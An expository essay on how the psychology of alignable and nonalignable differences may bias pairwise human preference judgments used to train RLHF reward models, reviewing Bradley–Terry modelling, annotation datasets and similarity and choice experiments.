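# How Alignable and Nonalignable Differences Distort Pairwise Human Preference Judgments

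## Two kinds of difference, and how pairwise judgments train reward models

Developers shape how language models answer partly through human comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, and a second model learns from many thousands of these picks to predict what people prefer. Psychologists have found that people choosing between two options tend to give more weight to differences on something both options have than to features only one has. If annotators do the same, their choices will differ from what they would value on reflection, and a language model trained on those choices may learn the same error.

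Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take for a headache. Answer A lists the amount per tablet, the hours to leave between tablets and the daily limit on separate lines. Answer B gives the same information in one tangled sentence, followed by a warning that taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding. Answer A includes no warning.

The dose is a commonality, since both answers contain it. The clarity of the dosing instructions is an alignable difference, because both answers have corresponding instructions and one set is easier to follow. The warning is a nonalignable difference, because nothing in answer A corresponds to it. Given time, most people would probably judge the warning more important than the clearer instructions, at least for a reader who might be on a blood thinner. A response's considered value is the worth an annotator would give it after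 weighing everything relevant in it. The worry is that a quick choice between A and B departs from considered value in a predictable direction.

The terms come from psychology. In *Structural Alignment in Comparison* (1994), Gentner and Markman proposed that people compare two things by structural alignment, the mental matching of corresponding parts. They illustrate this with two drawings, each showing one shape above another. The top shape is a circle in one drawing and a square in the other, and this difference is alignable because the two shapes play the same role. One drawing also contains a triangle with no counterpart in the other, which is a nonalignable difference.

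Gentner and Markman add that commonalities and differences are "determined relative to an interpretation", so whether a difference is alignable depends on how a person represents the two things as well as on the things themselves. When they scored the differences that students listed between pairs of words, they counted a bare negation ("you read a magazine, but you do not read a kitten") as nonalignable unless people normally represent the absence of the property explicitly. For example, a convertible is represented as a car without a roof, so the missing roof aligns with the roof on an ordinary car.

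The bleeding warning can be either an alignable or a nonalignable difference, for the same reason. An annotator who just notices that B "has a warning" has noticed unmatched content. Another annotator might count the warnings in each answer and find 1 in B and 0 in A. Both answers then have a value on the same attribute, so the difference is alignable, even though the text is the same. A pharmacist who expects every dosing answer to cover interactions would plausibly compare the answers this second way without prompting. The warning also makes B longer, and every answer has a length, so the same sentence can enter the comparison both as unmatched content and as part of a matched difference.

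Research on choice often uses tables of product features, where an attribute is shared if both options have a known value on it and unique if only one does. These terms fit text imperfectly. A shopper doesn't know the battery life of a camera whose listing omits it, whereas an annotator can see that answer A lacks the warning, though perhaps only after thinking to look.

### From a choice to a score

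The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to steer a model that has only learned to reproduce patterns in text. Annotators compare possible outputs, and developers use the comparisons to build a reward model that gives any response a single score. Developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Comparisons are appealing because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, which Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* calls one of the method's core intuitions.

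Each record in the training set holds a prompt, the response the annotator chose and the response the annotator rejected. To turn such records into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each option a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one option is that option's share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as *e* raised to a score *r* gives

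$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The strengths are then about 7.39 and 2.72, and A's share of the total is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the gap counts. The odds of choosing A are 2.72 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds is 1, which is the gap again. A score on its own therefore tells a developer little: as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts it, the absolute value "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning".

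Training runs this calculation backwards. Nobody knows the scores in advance, so developers look for the reward model whose scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on these methods, derives the resulting loss, the quantity that training drives down, for a prompt *x* with chosen response *y<sub>c</sub>* and rejected response *y<sub>r</sub>*:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

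When A's score is one point higher than B's, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator chose A and about 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The larger loss produces a larger correction, which raises B's score and lowers A's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and cautions that using the Bradley–Terry model does not imply that human values are single numbers. Developers use the model because it yields a simple loss.

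The annotator reads A and B together, but the standard reward model scores each response on its own. It is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a number at the end of the response, and the other response does not affect that number. So if annotators pass over the bleeding warning because answer A has nothing comparable, the reward model cannot represent that reason. It can only give answers with warnings a lower score than their considered value would justify, and it does this everywhere, including for responses that no annotator ever compared with anything.

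Developers then optimise the language model against the score. Lambert writes the objective as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where π is the language model under training and π<sub>ref</sub> the version it started from. The first term is the average score of the model's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting version, with β setting how heavy the penalty is. A cheaper option is to generate many responses, keep the ones with the highest scores and train on those. In either case a small error in the score can matter more than it would in a single judgment, since the optimisation goes looking for whatever raises the score.

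Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses. The issue remains because, as Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, these methods still rely on the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward function implicit in the language model.

### How annotators compare responses today

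Reward models are still usually trained on pairwise judgments. *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls single-score models fitted to pairwise human preferences the standard reward interface in RLHF. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that in practice almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings of individual responses as supplementary data. Collection methods vary, and most companies don't publish theirs.

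The best-documented large example is NVIDIA's open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which contains 40,476 comparisons, each judged by three to five annotators, with more than 6,400 annotators in all. Annotators pick one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), and justify the choice in a sentence or two. They cannot record a tie, but they can mark a pair in which neither response is valid. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was trained on a mixture of 82,000 preference pairs that included this dataset.

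Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) write in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that they allowed no ties in the NVIDIA data to make annotators take a side and look harder at differences, even minor ones. Annotators first scored each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose between the two. Because each task came with both responses, these scores differ slightly from separate ratings, which are given to one option seen alone.

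Filtering after collection can also remove pairs like the ibuprofen one. For each pair, the HelpSteer2-Preference team averaged the three annotations closest to one another, rounded the result to a whole number and dropped the pair if it came to zero, which removed 22% of the samples. If two annotators slightly prefer B for its warning and a third slightly prefers A for its layout, the average rounds to zero and the reward model never trains on that pair. Pairs in which a matched and an unmatched difference favor opposite responses seem especially likely to be dropped, though the published figures don't separate them out.

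Other projects allow ties. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared two responses to their own past queries side by side, one generated with access to personal memories and one without. They chose on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks, 148 were ties. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same response 68% of the time, or 59% for choices they had first marked as only slight preferences. With labels this noisy, a consistent bias toward one type of difference would be hard to spot in any single judgment, but it would remain in a large dataset even as the noise tends to average out.

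A few datasets start from more than two responses. Annotators for Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset, choose among four, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands each choice into three pairs, turning 3,144 English-language choices into 9,432 comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) explains that the dataset's creators sampled responses to differ from one another because ordinary sampling produces responses too similar to reveal what different people want. More varied responses probably also contain more unmatched content.

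Strength labels such as "much better" could in principle help a reward model learn that a bleeding warning matters more than a neat list, but developers often discard them before training. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert the developers reduced each rating to a binary signal for the reward model. If one annotator finds B much better because of the warning and another finds A slightly better because of the layout, A and B then get one win each.

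When developers keep the strength of preferences, they mostly adjust the loss by hand, and Afsharrad and colleagues list the usual methods. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin, as large as 3 for "significantly better", from the score gap, so the reward model had to separate such pairs more widely before the loss became small. NVIDIA multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference. Afsharrad and colleagues prefer to learn from the data how large a gap corresponds to each label. Lambert notes that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains.

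Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same point with another medical example. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model infers importance from how often people choose one response over the other, so it would treat the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked annotators how much they would pay to move from the worse response to the better one, collecting more than 25,000 answers. This helps when annotators see the importance of a difference but have no way to express it. It would help much less if the side-by-side format had already led them to underrate the warning, because they would base their price on the same comparison.

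Some reward models compare responses instead of scoring each one in isolation. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a generative reward model, a language model that produces its judgment as text, to compare all pairs of candidate responses to each prompt. Such a model takes both responses as input, so it could in principle learn to treat a warning differently depending on whether the other response has one. It would then reproduce the annotators' good and bad habits more closely.

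### The hypothesis

The concern about preference data rests on two claims. The first is that annotators who compare two responses side by side give unmatched content less weight than they would on reflection, perhaps because matching the responses part by part draws attention to the parts that match. The second is that a reward model trained on those choices reproduces the underweighting, and a language model optimised against it then learns to polish what every answer contains and neglect unmatched content such as the bleeding warning.

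Experiments outside AI have tested the claim about people many times, mostly with consumer products and choices between student applicants. Applying it to annotators takes some care because they compare responses of hundreds of words, whereas a product table has only a handful of entries. Annotators also often work from detailed instructions, which may lead them to check for missing content.

The claim about training is largely inference. A reward model presumably learns some of any consistent bias in its labels, because it learns only from those labels. But a training set also contains pairs in which both answers include a warning, or neither does, and the model's scores have to fit all the pairs at once, so the size of the inherited error is unclear. Lambert's *Preference Data* chapter lists several known labelling biases, including undue influence from the opening of a response, agreement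 with the user's stated beliefs, length and formatting, but it doesn't list alignability. Lambert also notes that the effect of subtle interface changes is not well studied. No published experiment appears to have varied whether a difference between two language-model responses was alignable and measured what annotators chose, let alone trained a reward model on those choices.

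## Theory of comparison and its tests in similarity and memory

The claim that people neglect unmatched features came from research on similarity, where it challenged an older theory that treats matched and unmatched differences alike. In most of these experiments, people judged how alike two things were or reported what they remembered about them, rather than judging which was better. The results apply to preference only to the extent that people compare things the same way when choosing between them.

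### The contrast model

Until the 1970s, most theories of similarity treated objects as points in a space, with similar objects lying close together. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) pointed out that people's judgments violate the rules of distance. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. Two points near a third can't be very far from each other. Yet Jamaica resembled Cuba because of geography and Cuba resembled Russia because of politics, while Jamaica and Russia had almost nothing in common.

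Tversky therefore described each object as a set of features. Let *a* and *b* be the two ibuprofen answers, and *A* and *B* the sets of features that a reader notices in them. Then *A* ∩ *B* holds the features that both answers have, *A* − *B* those that only *a* has, and *B* − *A* those that only *b* has. The contrast model gives the similarity of *a* to *b* as

$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

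where *f* measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are weights that can change with the task. Common features raise similarity and distinctive features lower it.

Suppose the dosing information in both answers has a salience of 6, and the clearer layout of *a* and the warning in *b* each have a salience of 2. With θ at 1 and the other weights at 0.5, similarity is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. Deleting the warning or making the layout of *a* as tangled as that of *b* would raise similarity to 5. The formula does not distinguish the layout, which is an alignable difference, from the warning, which is a nonalignable one.

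Tversky turned a scale into features by nesting the sets, so that a loud tone has all the features of a quieter tone and some more. Clarity can be treated the same way. Both answers are clear to some degree, but the clear instructions have all the features of the tangled ones and some more. Clarity is then an extra feature of *a*, as the warning is of *b*.

The model reproduces the asymmetry between North Korea and China by letting the weights α and β differ. These weights depend on which object has a feature, not on whether the other object has a corresponding one. Tversky's independence axiom makes that second dependence hard to add, because it requires the joint effects of any two of the three feature sets to keep the same ranking whatever the third set contains. If the weight of the warning depended on what corresponding feature *a* had, those rankings could change.

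The model can still assign the warning a low salience to describe a reader who overlooks it, but nothing in the model predicts that unmatched features in general will have low salience. *All Differences are not Created Equal* (Markman and Gentner, 1993) notes that the distinction between alignable and nonalignable differences is illusory on a purely featural account.

### How structural alignment works

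A plain list of features leaves out how the parts of a thing fit together. "Contains a circle, contains a square, has one shape above another" describes a circle above a square and equally well a square above a circle. The theory of structural alignment starts from richer descriptions, made up of entities (the objects), attributes (properties of a single object) and relations (which connect two or more). The drawings that Gentner and Markman use as their example look like this when written out:

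| | Left drawing | Right drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | above(circle, square) | above(square, circle) |
| Attributes | striped(circle), checked(square) | striped(square), checked(circle) |
| Other entity | triangle | none |

The comparison begins with a relation that both drawings share, "above". If two relations match, the things they connect must match too, a constraint called parallel connectivity. The upper shape on the left, a striped circle, therefore goes with the upper shape on the right, a striped square. Likewise, the checked square at the lower left goes with the checked circle at the lower right. Another constraint, one-to-one mapping, allows each element only one partner, so the circle on the left can't also go with the circle on the right.

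A person could instead match the drawings by shape, pairing circle with circle and square with square. The drawings would then share the two shapes, but the "above" relations would no longer match because their arguments would be reversed. Gentner and Markman assume that, other things being equal, people prefer the match that preserves the largest and deepest connected system of relations. They call this preference systematicity, and here it favours matching by position.

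Paired parts that agree show a commonality, such as the striped shape above a checked one in each drawing. An alignable difference is a difference between paired parts, such as the circle on top in one drawing and the square on top in the other. The triangle has no counterpart, so it is not in the list of pairs. To notice it, a person has to go back over the drawing and look for unpaired parts.

This explains why alignable differences are easy to find, but it doesn't by itself show that people miss nonalignable ones. A computer program could follow the same matching rules and then list the unmatched features with almost no extra computation. The idea that people tend to skip this extra step, or give its results little weight, is a separate assumption about attention that needs its own evidence.

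### Listing differences

The theory predicts that people will find it easier to say how a hotel differs from a motel than how it differs from a grapefruit, because similar things have more matching structure and therefore more alignable differences. A simple featural view predicts the opposite, because nearly anything true of a hotel is false of a grapefruit.

In *Splitting the Differences*, Markman and Gentner (1993) had people list the commonalities and differences of word pairs. People listed more commonalities and alignable differences for similar pairs, and more nonalignable differences for dissimilar pairs. Pairs with many commonalities also tended to have many alignable differences, but the number of commonalities did not predict the number of nonalignable differences. Overall, people listed more alignable than nonalignable differences.

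Gentner and Markman added time pressure in their 1994 experiments. They gave 32 students a sheet of 40 word pairs and five minutes to write one difference for as many pairs as they could, starting with the easiest. Half the pairs were similar, such as kitten and cat, and half were dissimilar, such as kitten and newspaper. Words that formed similar pairs for one group of students formed dissimilar pairs for the other, so both kinds of pair used the same 80 words. Another 40 students rated the similarity of the pairs on a nine-point scale, and the average was 7.00 for similar pairs and 1.67 for dissimilar pairs.

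The students might have written more about similar pairs just because those pairs drew their attention. Gentner and Markman therefore ran the task again with 48 new students, half of whom saw only similar pairs and half only dissimilar ones. The table gives the average number of differences per student.

| Experiment | Pairs | Alignable | Nonalignable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each student saw both kinds | Similar | 8.97 | 2.47 | 11.44 |
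| | Dissimilar | 3.88 | 2.00 | 5.88 |
| Each student saw one kind | Similar | 15.63 | 2.79 | 18.42 |
| | Dissimilar | 11.54 | 2.25 | 13.79 |

In both experiments, alignable differences account for nearly all of the advantage of similar pairs, and the small gaps in nonalignable differences are not statistically significant. The students also did not seem to be listing differences along one convenient dimension, such as size. In the mixed experiment, the seven most common types of difference made up only 62% of the answers for similar pairs, while the four most common made up 76% for dissimilar pairs.

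Even for dissimilar pairs, 84% of the differences in the repeat experiment were alignable. The scoring may account for part of this apparent neglect of nonalignable differences. If a student wrote that a kitten is an animal and a newspaper is an object, the difference would have counted as alignable because it states two contrasting properties. If the student wrote that a kitten is an animal and a newspaper isn't, it would usually have counted as nonalignable, though the thought is much the same. English speakers asked for a difference may simply prefer to name a property for both items.

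Response times would avoid some of this difficulty. Markman and Gentner mention pilot results in which people began typing sooner when giving an alignable difference for an item than when giving a nonalignable one. But speed and frequency both measure how easily a difference comes to mind. Someone can think of a difference at once and still consider it trivial, so these tasks provide little evidence of how much weight it would get in a judgment. Gentner and Markman also leave open whether other instructions could make differences easier to find for dissimilar pairs.

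### Effects on similarity and memory

In experiments published in 1996, Markman and Gentner tested how much alignable and nonalignable differences affect similarity judgments. *Clarifying the Role of Alignability in Similarity Comparisons* (Jameson, Gentner and colleagues, 2005) describes one in which people saw a picture of an archer aiming at a bull's-eye, along with two altered versions. In one version, a bird replaced the bull's-eye as the archer's target. In the other, the archer still aimed at the bull's-eye, and the bird appeared elsewhere in the scene. People judged the version with the bird as target less similar to the original, as the theory predicts.

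The contrast model can also explain that result. Replacing the bull's-eye removes one feature and adds another, whereas adding a bird only adds one. If the bird and the bull's-eye stand out about equally, replacement should lower similarity more, whether or not people match the parts.

Another comparison in the 1996 work is harder to explain this way. Markman and Gentner varied an object in the picture while keeping its role the same. The same change affected rated similarity more when the object had a counterpart in the other picture than when it had none. People seem to look more closely at what an object is when they have something to compare it with.

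If matched objects get more attention, people should also remember them better. Markman and Gentner tested this in *The Effects of Alignability on Memory* (1997) using ten base pictures, each showing two separate events. In one, a pig sprays mud on a tractor and angers a farmer, while a helicopter blows over a hayloft. Some people compared this picture with one in which a baby makes a mess on a wall and angers its mother, so the pig matched the baby and the helicopter had no match. Others compared it with a picture of a fan blowing something over, so the helicopter matched the fan and the pig had no match.

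Thirty-six people from the Columbia University community rated the similarity of ten such pairs, then spent about half an hour on an unrelated task before a surprise memory test. On each page of the test, they saw one object from a base picture and were asked to recall everything they could about the scene. They recalled an average of 2.35 pieces of information when the object had been an alignable difference and 1.32 when it had been a nonalignable one. They recalled at least one thing on 55% of trials with alignable cues and 37% with nonalignable cues. They also wrongly included fewer details from other pictures with alignable cues (0.40 per cue) than with nonalignable cues (0.64).

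This is the best controlled of the early experiments. The same pig is a matched object for some people and an unmatched one for others, so the advantage can't come from pigs being more memorable than helicopters. But the unmatched object belonged to a whole event with no counterpart, which is a larger omission than a sentence missing from one of two answers. Annotators can also look back at both answers before choosing, so poor memory half an hour later would matter less than what they attended to during the comparison.

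People sometimes fill in features that an option's description leaves out. UC Santa Cruz's *Memory research sheds light on why older adults ‘accentuate the positive’* recounts research by Mather, Knight and McCaffrey (2005) on choices between options that lacked directly comparable features. Adults of all ages tended to fill the gaps with contrasting features and later remember these as part of what they had read. For example, a tenant who knows that apartment A has hardwood floors, but knows nothing about the floors in apartment B, might infer that B has carpets and later recall this as a fact.

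Budson, Mather and Chong looked for the same effects in people with mild Alzheimer's disease and did not find them (*Memory for choices in Alzheimer's disease*). They suggest that these patients are less likely to compare options feature by feature. That would fit the idea that comparing options creates these false memories, although memory damage could presumably remove the pattern in other ways.

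The apartment result suggests that people do not always neglect nonalignable differences. The tenant keeps the hardwood floor in the comparison by imagining what the other apartment's floor is like, which makes the difference alignable. Apartment A's known advantage then shrinks if the tenant imagines pleasant new carpets and grows if the tenant imagines stained ones. Text leaves less room for invention because anyone can check that answer A has no warning, but an annotator who reads quickly might still credit answer A with some general caution that it never gives.

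### The dispute over geometric figures

Gentner and Markman (1997) predicted in a review that alignable differences reduce similarity more than nonalignable ones do. Estes and Hasson (2001), in *Structural Alignment in Similarity and Difference of Simple Visual Stimuli*, tested this with figures much like those Gentner and Markman used to explain their theory. The standard figure was a square and a white circle, one above the other. One variant added a black triangle beside them, a nonalignable difference. The other variants made an alignable change by turning the white circle black, changing the relation between the shapes, or replacing one of them with a different object.

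Estes and Hasson showed people two variants at a time. Some participants picked the one more similar to the standard, and others picked the one more different from it. According to the theory, participants should have judged the figure with the extra triangle to be more similar.

| Alignable change set against the added triangle | Chose the alignable change as more similar | Chose the added triangle as more different |
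|---|---|---|
| Colour | 74% | 72% |
| Relation between the shapes | 69% | 68% |
| Object | 53% | 50% |

Adding a triangle lowered similarity more than changing the colour or arrangement did, and about as much as changing an object. No alignable change lowered it more than the added triangle. The results did support one part of the theory, because larger alignable changes lowered similarity more than smaller ones, as Markman and Gentner had found in 1996.

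These comparisons are not quite fair to the theory, because the differences vary in size as well as in kind. Adding a whole shape is a bigger change than recolouring one. Jameson and colleagues note in a footnote that an unmatched elephant might well outweigh a matched flea. The prediction assumes all else is equal, but nobody has a common unit for the size of a colour change and the size of an extra triangle. Swapping one object for another is probably the closest match in size to adding one, and people split almost evenly between those two changes. That is much weaker evidence against the theory than the 74%, though it still isn't what the theory predicts.

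Estes and Hasson published a fuller critique as *The importance of being nonalignable* (2004). As Jameson and colleagues describe it, one of its experiments followed the logic of the 1996 work. The standard was a square above a circle. Some figures replaced the circle with a similar shape, an oval, or a dissimilar one, a triangle. Others kept the whole standard and added an oval or a triangle at the side. People rated how similar each figure was to the standard.

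When the new shape replaced the circle, the figure with the oval seemed more similar to the standard than the figure with the triangle, but the choice of shape made no difference when it was added at the side. Structural alignment predicts this pattern. However, the figures with an added shape received lower similarity ratings overall than the figures with a replacement, which is the opposite of what structural alignment predicts. Estes and Hasson concluded that the distinction between alignable and nonalignable differences is valid, but that alignable differences are not the more important kind.

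Jameson and colleagues, who include Gentner, replied that participants may have been comparing the *number* of shapes. Every figure has some number of shapes, so two against three is an alignable difference. Estes and Hasson had listed this as a possible explanation in 2001, but in 2004 they argued against it on the grounds that if people had treated the added shape as alignable, it should have mattered whether the shape was an oval or a triangle. Jameson and colleagues seem right to answer that both of those figures contain three shapes, so a person going by number would have no reason to rate them differently.

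To get direct evidence, they repeated the original choice task with 37 students and asked after each choice, "What factors influenced your decision?" The students chose the figure with two shapes 76% of the time, much as before. About 31% of their explanations mentioned number, as in "2 items as opposed to 3", and about 40% mentioned the extra shape. (The paper prints "alignable difference" beside the 40%, but its coding scheme had no such category, so this is presumably a slip for "nonalignable".) Students who mentioned number tended to choose the figure with two shapes (correlation 0.43), and those who mentioned the extra shape tended to choose the figure that contained it (correlation 0.38).

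Jameson and colleagues take this to mean that the extra shape mattered to people who counted and hardly mattered to people who saw it as an addition. But the students explained their choices after making them, so the choices could have shaped the explanations. Anyone who has just picked the three-shape figure as more similar will naturally say that it is the same thing with a triangle added. Students also mentioned number in under a third of the explanations, while the two-shape figure won about three quarters of the choices, so counting can't explain the whole preference unless many students counted without saying so.

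The other experiment tests whether number matters less in a richer figure, as it should if people fall back on number because two shapes offer so little structure to match. A change from nine shapes to ten is also harder to notice than a change from two to three. Fifty-six students saw a standard figure of nine shapes in a regular three-by-three grid. One variant replaced a shape inside the grid, and the other left the grid alone and added a tenth shape outside it. This time, students chose the figure with the added shape as more similar to the standard 81% of the time, and only one student mentioned number.

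So the effect of an added element reversed when the figures became more complex. Jameson and colleagues suggest that real-life comparisons typically involve such rich structure, which would make their grid a better guide than Estes and Hasson's pairs of shapes. But the grid changed both the amount of structure and the relative size of the numerical change, and they acknowledge that they had yet to separate the two. A shape outside a tidy grid may also look separate from the figure. And the contrast model could again explain the result, because a replacement creates distinctive features in both figures, while an addition creates them in only one.

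The larger worry is that the reply makes the theory harder to test. "There is an extra triangle" and "there are three shapes instead of two" describe the same fact, but on this account the first is a nonalignable difference and the second an alignable one. If researchers can decide which description people used after seeing the results, almost any result will fit the theory. Jameson and colleagues reduce this problem by specifying in advance that number should matter when there are few objects and little structure. Tversky admitted a similar weakness in his own theory, which is that any test of its axioms assumes a particular interpretation of the features.

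Both sides can accept that people examine an object more closely when it has a counterpart. They still dispute whether an unmatched element as a whole counts for less, and the answer seems to depend on how much else there is to match. The effect may also differ between pictures and text. In later experiments, Tversky started from the finding that common components carry relatively more weight in verbal descriptions than in pictures, and found that imposing structure on a description reduced that weight. Results from circles and triangles may therefore not apply directly to paragraphs.

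A model response has far more structure than two shapes, which would favour the theory of structural alignment. But going from no warnings to one is as noticeable a change in number as going from two shapes to three. The oval and triangle experiment also suggests that an annotator might notice the extra sentence in ibuprofen answer B, and give it some credit, but pay little attention to what it says. A warning about serious bleeding would then earn about as much credit as a stock reminder to consult a doctor.

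## Choice experiments on shared and unique attributes

The first experiments on this question predate the theory of structural alignment. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, showed people pairs of students and asked them to predict the difference between the two students' college grade averages. Each student had two scores. Both might have a score for English skills, while only student A had one for quantitative aptitude and only student B had one for the need to achieve success. In this pair, English skills is the shared attribute and the other two are unique.

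To find out how much each score counted, Slovic and MacPhillamy fitted regressions to the predictions. In its simplest form, such a regression describes the predicted lead of student A as

$$D=k+w_E(E_A-E_B)+w_Q\,Q_A-w_N\,N_B$$

where *E*, *Q* and *N* are the scores for English, quantitative aptitude and need to achieve, *k* is a constant and each *w* is a weight. After someone has judged many pairs, the analyst looks for the weights that bring the formula closest to that person's answers. If *w<sub>E</sub>* came out at 0.02, a lead of ten points in English would be worth 0.2 of a grade point to that person. In other pairs English is a unique attribute, so the analyst can also estimate its weight in that role.

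Across five experiments, people gave an attribute more weight when both students had a score on it than when only one did. Arguably the weights should match, because a student's English score doesn't predict grades any better when the other student's English score is also given. Assuming that a student with a missing score was average wouldn't explain the difference, since that would change the constant but not the weights.

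Slovic and MacPhillamy attribute this to ease of comparison. If two students score 80 and 70 in English, a reader can immediately tell who is ahead, even without knowing how English scores relate to grades. To compare an aptitude score of 80 with a need-to-achieve score of 70, the reader must first decide what each score is worth.

*The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice* (Kivetz and Simonson, 2000) lists five ways Slovic and MacPhillamy tried to reduce the extra weight people gave the shared attribute, none of which worked. They put all the scores on the same scale, described how each score was distributed, warned people about the bias, gave feedback after each judgment that favoured equal weights, and paid people for weighting the attributes equally.

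The failed warning matters for annotation because the obvious remedy is to tell annotators in the guidelines not to neglect content that only one response has. That instruction might still help annotators find such content in two long answers, which they must do before they can weigh it. People in the grade task had only four scores to read and could hardly overlook one, so the warning could only help them weigh the scores.

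### What people mention when they choose

Slovic and MacPhillamy had no theory of comparison to connect predicting grades with choosing, which is a different task. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) supplied one in *Comparison and choice*. They argued that judging similarity and making decisions involve many of the same steps, including matching up the parts of the options, and that the weight of an attribute depends on which options are under consideration. Their running example is a school deciding which of three job candidates to interview first, where one résumé lists teaching ratings or hobbies and the others don't.

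Medin and colleagues themselves raise the objection that common properties make two things similar but may be irrelevant to choosing between them. If all three candidates have a teaching certificate, it can't help anyone choose between them. Medin and colleagues reply that choosers also compare each option with a standard or ideal, so shared properties can still affect the choice. In this case, the certificate counts because the ideal candidate has one.

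Markman and Medin (1995) tested the idea by having people choose between video games and then justify their choices. The justifications included more alignable than nonalignable information. But people might find alignable information easier to put into a justification, even if it hadn't determined their choices.

Lindemann and Markman (1996), in *Alignability and Attribute Importance in Choice*, addressed part of this problem by recording people while they chose. They also asked whether people still favour matched facts when the unmatched ones are important. They wrote pairs of short paragraphs describing invented colleges in the style of a college guide. Each pair contained two alignable differences, such as the housing options at each college, and two nonalignable ones, such as a sentence about teaching quality that appeared in only one description. Across four versions, every sentence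 was matched for some participants and unmatched for others.

Fifty-six people from the Columbia University community read four such pairs and each time picked a college for a younger sibling to apply to. Thirty-two typed a justification after each choice, and the other 24 thought aloud while choosing. A participant could mention at most eight differences of each kind over the four pairs. On average, participants who typed justifications mentioned 2.94 alignable and 1.81 nonalignable differences, while those who thought aloud mentioned 5.96 and 3.66. Twenty of the 24 people who thought aloud mentioned more alignable than nonalignable differences, and two mentioned more nonalignable ones.

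Another 60 people rated how important the statements were. Importance made little difference to what the choosers mentioned. The people thinking aloud mentioned matched facts from the less important half of the topics 2.92 times on average, and unmatched facts from the more important half only 1.58 times. One of them, choosing between "Mountwell" and "Hillsdale", discussed the two matched facts, access to professors and the variety of majors. They never mentioned Mountwell's emphasis on teaching or Hillsdale's excellent academic reputation, and said the colleges were "just really similar".

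This result is limited by how little the topics differed in importance. On a five-point scale, the less important topics had average ratings between 2.73 and 3.60, and the more important ones between 3.75 and 4.40. Importance therefore had little chance to affect choices, as Lindemann and Markman partly admit. A warning about serious bleeding and a tidier list of doses probably differ more in importance than any two topics in that set.

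Lindemann and Markman also didn't analyse which college people picked, because they were interested in how people used the information. The choices would have been hard to interpret anyway. Each college was better on one of the alignable differences, and the two unmatched sentences were either both positive or both neutral, so neither kind of difference clearly favoured one college.

Another result from the ratings complicates the idea that people undervalue unmatched content. Some raters saw each statement next to its counterpart, and others saw it alone. Both groups scored how positive it was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

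| Statement | Seen beside its counterpart | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 5.86 | 6.17 |
| Neutral | 4.04 | 4.81 |

Both positive and neutral statements looked better alone, and the neutral ones gained more. For instance, a statement that students generally live in double rooms, with some singles for seniors who ask, sounds mildly pleasant until the reader sees that another college has singles for nearly everyone who wants one. When Lindemann and Markman kept only the 12 pairs in which raters clearly saw the positive statement as better, the gap between positive and neutral was 2.22 points for matched statements and 1.11 for unmatched ones.

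People in these experiments mentioned unmatched facts less, but rated them more favourably and distinguished less sharply between good and mediocre ones. If annotators behave the same way, the bleeding warning in ibuprofen answer B could count for less than the clearer layout of answer A, while a bland extra sentence elsewhere could get too much credit. The second effect would favour padding, so it differs from a general neglect of unmatched content.

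### Choices between brands

Marketing researchers studied this question because new products usually have to compete with an established one. A new brand can improve on an attribute the established brand already has, or it can offer one the established brand lacks. Zhang and Markman (1998) compared these strategies in three experiments. People remembered the distinguishing attributes of later brands better when those attributes were alignable with the first brand's, and listed them more often when describing how they had reached a judgment. The later brands had better attributes than the first brand, but people came to prefer them only when the better attributes were alignable differences.

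Zhang and Markman's work is closer to the concern about annotators because it involves preference as well as attention. Suppose the first camera on the market runs for eight hours on a charge. On their account, a later rival that runs for twelve hours has a good chance of overtaking it, but an equally good rival whose advantage is a waterproof case does not. However, the brands arrived one after another, so memory probably mattered more than it would for an annotator who can see both responses at once.

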